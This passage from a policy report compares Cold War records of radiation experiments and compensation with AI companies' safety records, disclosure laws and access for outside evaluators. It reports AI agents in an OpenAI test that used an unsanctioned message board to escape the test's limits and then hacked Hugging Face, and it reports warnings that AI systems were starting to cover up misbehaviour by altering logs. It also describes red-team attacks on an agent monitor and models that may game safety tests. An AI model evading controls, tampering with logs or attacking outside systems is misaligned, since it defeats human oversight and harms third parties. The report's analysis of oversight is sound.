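| 11 | Create a public forum to interpret research ethics | Accepted | Gave much of this work to the commission |
| 12 | Protect military personnel from pressure to volunteer | Accepted | Would bar officers from helping to select volunteers |
| 13 | Strengthen oversight and penalties, and cover private research | Changed | Left wider coverage and new penalties to Congress |
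| 14 | Consider a system to compensate future research injuries | Refused | Relied on existing courts and insurance |
| 15 | Require consent and independent review for secret human research | Changed | Promised consent, but no independent panel |
| 16 | Have an independent panel review secret environmental releases | Changed | Left reviews to the Environmental Protection Agency, with permanent files |
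| 17 | Organize and open records, and keep lists of those destroyed | Changed | Accepted most of it, but not the complete lists |
| 18 | Review the CIA's record keeping and old research files | Accepted | Both reviews had begun |

By this count the government accepted nine recommendations, changed eight and refused one. But it rejected the independent panels proposed in both recommendations about secret activities, where outsiders are least likely to discover a problem. The Department of Energy defended the decision on environmental releases by arguing that such releases were extremely rare and that a new body would add bureaucracy without necessarily improving protection. The Environmental Protection Agency was at least separate from the agencies that would carry out the releases, but the committee had found that the EPA kept no records of releases it had reviewed in secret.

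### Rules for secret research on people

Federal research on people follows the Common Rule, a set of regulations that agencies adopted together in 1991. The committee had found that officials could sometimes waive consent even in secret research. In a memorandum of March 27, 1997, Clinton told agencies to propose changes to the Common Rule that would:

- require informed consent in all secret studies
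- tell subjects that the research was classified and, except in some low-risk studies, which agency was sponsoring it
- put at least one person from outside the government on the ethics board
- let any board member who objected appeal to the head of the agency and, if necessary, to the president's science adviser
- make agencies keep permanent records and declassify them as soon as appropriate.

Each agency would also disclose every year how many secret studies it had conducted and how many people had taken part. The committee had wanted a panel of outsiders with security clearances. A single outsider is easier to outvote, but the right of appeal would have given that person some power.

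Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, called the government's response "an important milestone" but said that much work remained. The promised amendment to the Common Rule does not seem to have been adopted. The 2017 revision of the rule added no separate section on classified research and kept a provision that lets agency heads waive its requirements. The Defense and Energy Departments have put similar protections into their own directives. These bind each department, but a department can rewrite its directives more easily than a government-wide regulation.

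### Opened records and political pressure

Opened records were most important for the people the government had used in experiments, while the mass compensation programs resulted more from politics. Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) three years before the Openness Initiative began, after the downwinders and miners had lost in court. Miners' testimony about how hard it was to prove their exposure then helped persuade the Advisory Committee to recommend easier rules.

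The different treatment of Hanford and St. Louis shows how much political support matters. Although Hanford's records were opened, the renewed act does not cover the plant's neighbors, and those who wanted compensation had to sue its contractors. A lack of evidence of harm does not seem to explain the difference. The Hanford thyroid study found no clear effect, but federal scientists had not established that radiation caused the elevated cancer rates near St. Louis either.

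St. Louis had a senator, Josh Hawley, who made compensation a priority, and reporters had published a large investigation in 2023. By May 2026, Missourians had received $101.95 million, nearly a third of all the money paid by then under the renewed act, according to his office's *Hawley Applauds $100 Million Milestone for Missouri Radiation Survivors*. The documents helped Hawley argue for the law, but Hanford's documents did not lead to the same result without comparable support in Congress.

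### Are the payments too generous or too narrow?

The National Academies' *Assessment of the Scientific Information* concluded that fallout was unlikely to have been a substantial cause of cancer in most people covered by the original act. If fallout raises the risk of a cancer by 5 percent, for example, it accounts for five of every 105 cases. Paying each of the 105 patients $100,000 would cost $10.5 million, or $2.1 million for each cancer that fallout caused. If radon caused more than half of the lung cancers in uranium miners, the same payments would cost less than $200,000 for each cancer that radon caused.

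Defenders of the act can reply that it compensates people for a risk the government imposed on them without warning, and that stricter rules have their own costs. By 1997 the government had spent more on estimating veterans' radiation doses than on paying the veterans, which the Department of Energy explained by saying that most doses had turned out to be low. The Advisory Committee thought that how strictly to require proof of causation was a policy choice that "depends on values, not science." Science can still inform that choice by showing how many people would be paid under a given rule for cancers that radiation did not cause.

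The remedies were also too narrow, even though they paid many people whose cancers had other causes. Most subjects of experiments remain unidentified, and some exposed communities have no program. In August 2026, Guam's delegate to Congress, James Moylan, introduced a bill to expand RECA again (Obee, 2026, *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here*).

Delay especially harmed people who fell ill early, because many died before they could claim compensation. Their families can sometimes collect the money, but under the 2025 rules for Manhattan Project waste, they receive $25,000, half of what a living patient gets.

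## What AI developers record, how long they keep it and who can open it

The families of the plutonium patients received payments partly because the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) papers from 1947 survived and a presidential committee had the authority to demand them. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) keep comparable records, including tests of their systems' dangers and risk assessments that few outsiders have read. But these companies are private, so most of the laws that eventually opened government files do not apply to them.

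An incident in July 2026 shows why outsiders might want such records. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. The agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board to get around the test's limits, then hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. This account comes from the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter in which the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the British government whether companies had to report such incidents.

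### Records a later reviewer would need

Someone trying to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack ten years from now would need more than the finished model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use.

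| Record | What a reviewer could learn | What outsiders know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | What the model could do, and how good the tests were | Companies publish summaries, and a few outsiders have seen internal tests |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, and when the company found out | California receives some in confidence |
| Training and agent logs | What the model did at each step, often with its written reasoning | Companies show selected transcripts to some evaluators |
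| Internal risk assessments | How dangerous the staff thought the model was | Some exist in a public and a private version |
| Deployment decisions | Who approved a release, and who objected | Companies publish their procedures, but rarely the record of a particular decision |
| Model weights | How the model behaves in tests that nobody had yet invented | Every model has them, but a company may not say whether it has kept an old set |

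Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns its input into output. A later reviewer who had them could run an old model again and test it with newer methods, whereas nobody can go back and measure the thyroid of a child who lived near Hanford in 1945. The reviewer would also need the software and instructions the company used with the model, since an agent may behave quite differently without its tools.

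Outsiders already know that some closed records exist. METR, a nonprofit, reviews risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In one review, METR noted that the company had relied on unpublished tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of its staff. A court or legislature could ask Anthropic for these records by description, whereas Eileen Welsome started with only a footnote.

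Cold War officials could destroy a reactor's operating log, but an AI system may be able to change its own logs without anyone's help. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and recommended protecting the tools that record their actions as security-critical equipment. A reviewer of AI logs may have to check whether the system under investigation could have changed them.

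### What the laws require companies to keep

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

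A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't specify when the five years begin, though the date of publication seems the natural reading.

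This duty covers only the passages that a company cuts from a published document, not the test results, logs or weights behind it. Because the company only has to publish summaries, it can leave a finding out and have nothing to redact. Brookhaven's scientists did much the same in January 1965, when they drafted a report on reactor accidents without any damage figures. Under a rule like California's, the AEC would have had no redaction to explain and no duty to keep the calculations. This is an inference from the law's wording, and another part of the law limits what a company could leave out, because it bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

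California also requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The term covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
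- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The Hugging Face attack may not have qualified. The parliamentary letter mentions no deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale, so only the provision on deception could apply. A lawyer could argue that the agents deceived their developer by using an unsanctioned message board to escape a test's limits, but another could argue that the message board was not deceptive, or that the attack did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

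New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter about records. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have required large developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety plan for as long as the model was in use plus five years, and to retain detailed test results, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). State officials could have obtained the unredacted plan, and an independent auditor would have checked the company's safety plan every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

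Hochul had signed the law on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version, which she approved in March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says companies may redact their reports on grounds similar to California's, but must justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, according to Davis Polk.

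California had retreated in a similar way when its governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have required companies to keep their unredacted safety plans for as long as the public could use the model plus five years, and to let the attorney general see them, according to the California Legislature.

The European Union's AI Act requires more documentation. Developers of general-purpose models must keep up-to-date technical records of how they trained and tested each model, including evaluation results, and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the records for ten years after the model goes on the market. Developers of the most capable models must also document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job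 applicants, documentation must be kept for at least ten years and automatic logs for at least six months.

| Law | What companies must keep | How long | What the public may not see | Public records law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | Trade secrets, and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' reports are exempt |
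| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Information redacted from published reports | 5 years | Much the same | The state's general law exempts trade secrets |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical records of training and testing | 10 years for a non-EU developer's representative | Most of the technical records, which go to regulators | People can request documents the Commission holds, but it can usually protect commercial interests |

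If a company releases a model in January 2026 and withdraws it three years later, current state laws would let the company destroy the unredacted information in January 2031, assuming the five years run from publication. New York's original rule would have required it to keep the safety plan until January 2034, and the European representative must keep its copy until January 2036.

These periods are short by Cold War standards. The AEC released its 1965 accident study after eight years, and the plutonium report and the first papers on the Green Run came out after more than 20. Under a five-year rule, officials could have destroyed all of them before any outsider read them, and a ten-year rule would have protected only the accident study. Neither California's law nor the EU's requires a company to keep a model's weights.

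### Public records law and private companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are not federal agencies, so nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to request test results from them. The law covers a company's document only if an agency obtains a copy. This puts AI reviewers at a disadvantage compared with the people who sought Cold War records, because the AEC had commissioned the accident study itself and held many of its contractors' reports.

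Even when an agency has a copy, it can often withhold it as confidential commercial information. An important 1992 ruling on this concerned nuclear safety reports. After the Three Mile Island accident, utilities set up an institute to investigate safety problems at their plants, and it gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the understanding that the commission would not publish them. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a group Ralph Nader had founded, requested the reports under FOIA. A federal appeals court ruled that an agency could withhold information a company had provided voluntarily if the company would not normally release it to the public. The judges worried that companies would otherwise stop sharing such information.

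The same reasoning would probably cover most of what AI companies give federal testers under voluntary agreements, though this is an inference from the nuclear case. An agency may learn about a hazard because it has agreed not to tell anyone else, including the public.

California's exemption is harder to justify on those grounds, because it covers reports that companies have to submit anyway. Its defenders could still argue that a company expecting publication would write as little as the law allows. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual summary of incidents without company names or trade secrets. State officials may pass the full incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

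### What outside evaluators can see

Some companies show outsiders more than the law requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators extensive access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. In October 2026, the company announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access."

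METR's earlier reviews show why such access is useful. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied that the report's evidence was inadequate. The report had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed with the conclusion because later evidence supported it. Readers of the public report could have criticized its reasoning but could not have found the miscounted answer. For a separate report on whether the same model might sabotage work, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and Anthropic staff answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

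The company's next major report, in August, covered how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. The company told the public that the work was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

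The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it made an uncertain estimate look safely below that figure. The AEC's letter to Congress in June 1965 had a similar fault. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

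METR published its own, broader study on the same day, November 5. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The evaluators had interviewed staff and seen forecasts, test scores for unreleased models, and data on training and computing power.

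According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public did not see it. Anthropic's stated reason was that other companies could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

This is a better reason than the AEC gave in 1947, when it worried about lawsuits and public opinion. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing methods that speed it up could add to the danger. But the same redactions protect the company from competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A second group of reviewers would be most useful for evidence of this kind.

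METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. People searching for Cold War records seldom had anything like this. A later reviewer will know roughly what to ask for, even if nobody can read the evidence now.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask about METR's report and its redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it could not provide the unredacted report because the information was too sensitive. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

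Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. This time the legislators proposed confidentiality, whereas in 1956 the AEC had offered Congress its report on the Detroit reactor on confidential terms and the Joint Committee had refused those terms. In the United States, Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, since a subpoena would not depend on the company's consent.

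OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. The four publish their own findings, but OpenAI can ask them to redact information or delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also examine raw written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the staff.

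Transluce controls what is in its report, except that OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also disclose which records it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

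OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the company had not met its commitment. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

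The restriction on internal-only models is serious if Apollo Research is right that some of the worst risks may arise before release. Transluce could find such a risk and report it to the board's committee, but the public might not learn of it. The committee oversees the company but is also part of its governance, so its review would not be fully independent.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks relying on evaluators' private judgment is the wrong approach for now. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might undermine human control. Companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could verify, and models that do well on safety tests may have learned to game them. Developing better standards therefore requires public evidence.

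The history of reactor risk assessment supports Cotra's argument. Rasmussen's methods were new in 1974, and critics outside the AEC could challenge his figures within months because they had the draft. If only one approved evaluator had read it, its errors might have lasted longer. But the draft gave little help to anyone building a bomb, while evidence about AI research might help companies build more powerful models. Her argument is therefore strongest for evidence about how well safety tests and monitoring work, and weaker for details of how to train a model.

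### Disclosure through the courts

Lawsuits can force the disclosure of private records that FOIA does not cover. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can punish a party for destroying evidence it had a duty to keep. Companies can usually keep sensitive papers confidential while exchanging them with the other side. But the public can generally read what either side files in court, unless a judge seals it.

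New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm to children, and the lawsuit made internal records about the safety of Meta's AI chatbots public. A January 2026 court filing disclosed messages from early 2024 in which the company's safety staff objected to romantic chatbots that minors could use, Reuters reported. Meta said the state's selection of messages was misleading. The messages became public after about two years, much sooner than any of the Cold War records.

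Courts can also stop a company from deleting records. In May 2025, during a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order invaded its users' privacy. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September.

Someone must have a legal claim before any of this can happen. Children harmed by a chatbot may have one, and so may a company whose servers an agent has hacked. A test showing that a model came close to causing a catastrophe may give nobody a reason to sue. The companies involved can also settle before any documents reach the public file.

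### How AI records differ from Cold War files

AI companies replace their models so quickly that even a short delay can make a review obsolete. METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, and by late September it had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An eight-year delay, like that of the AEC's accident study, would probably span many generations of models. The old records could still be relevant if the company had kept the same training methods and safety tests.

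Private ownership also makes records less likely to survive. Other agencies inherited the AEC's files when Congress abolished it, but when a company closes, its creditors may have no reason to preserve old safety tests. A company still in business can generally delete any records that no law, contract or lawsuit requires it to keep. The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring member countries to decide how the documentation of high-risk systems will stay available if a company goes bankrupt, but California's law has no such provision.

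AI logs should be much easier to search than the old files that Department of Energy staff had to read page by page. The logs are already electronic, so software can search them for a phrase or a type of behavior. Searching helps only if the company recorded the right events and somebody can still read the format. The Smithsonian's research index was also electronic, but by 1994 its technicians could not read the tape.

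Some secrecy is also easier to defend than the secrecy around Hanford's iodine releases. In October 2026, employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, described three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, in which they discovered several new weaknesses. Publishing full details before OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses could have helped an attacker or shown future AI agents how to escape detection. Much of that danger should disappear once the company has replaced the system.

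### Release dates, outside copies and bans on deletion

Neither the three laws nor the published terms for METR's and Transluce's work set a date on which redacted evidence must become public. The precedents for such a date are government rules, such as Britain's 30-year rule and President Clinton's 25-year rule. Applying the idea to AI companies is an extrapolation, and periods that long would be of little use.

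Much of the commercial information might be suitable to disclose two or three years after a model's release. If progress is about twice as fast as it was, trade secrets should lose their value sooner, though methods that a company still uses may remain valuable. Information that could help someone build a biological weapon would need separate treatment, because old designs can be useful to beginners, as Iraq's uranium program showed. Companies would also have to keep the records until the disclosure date, so a rule requiring disclosure after ten years would achieve little where the law lets them destroy the same information after five.

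Fixed release dates could discourage candor. Employees may not write a skeptical memo if they know it will be public in three years, while they still work for the company. Releasing test results and incident reports first and individual opinions later would reduce this problem, much as FOIA separates facts from advice.

Depositing a copy elsewhere would protect records even if nobody could read them yet. SB 1047 and New York's original law partly applied this idea by giving state officials access to unredacted safety plans, and Byrne's request would give Parliament a confidential copy of the METR report. A second set of papers can matter a great deal, as it did after Sidney Gottlieb destroyed MKULTRA's main files.

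But anyone who keeps copies becomes a target. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March attackers stole a digital key and used it to run up charges on publicly available models. In May others systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. An archive holding several companies' secrets would attract more capable attackers. Stolen model weights would be worse than stolen reports because the thief could run the model.

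A company could avoid most of this risk by depositing only a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code calculated from its contents. Nobody can reconstruct a long document from its code. Changing even one character of the record produces a different code, so a later reviewer could detect tampering. None of the three laws requires companies to deposit fingerprints. A fingerprint would help reveal whether an AI agent had altered a log, but it could not restore a deleted file.

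Bans on deletion would deal with that more directly. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment is useful but voluntary, and it would lapse if the company closed. The Department of Energy's 1990 order to keep health-related records could be a model for a broader rule, although it came too late for many files.

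A rule against deletion could cover only weights, safety tests and the logs of serious incidents. A ban on deleting anything would go too far, because AI companies hold enormous numbers of private conversations that users have good reasons to want erased, as the dispute over OpenAI's logs showed. In July 2026 METR outlined what outside investigators should find out after an AI agent violates people's intentions and what access they might need. That access would be of little use if the company had already deleted the logs, so an incident could trigger a duty to preserve them, as the prospect of a lawsuit does now. The duty would have to cover near misses as well as injuries, or the Hugging Face attack might fall outside it.
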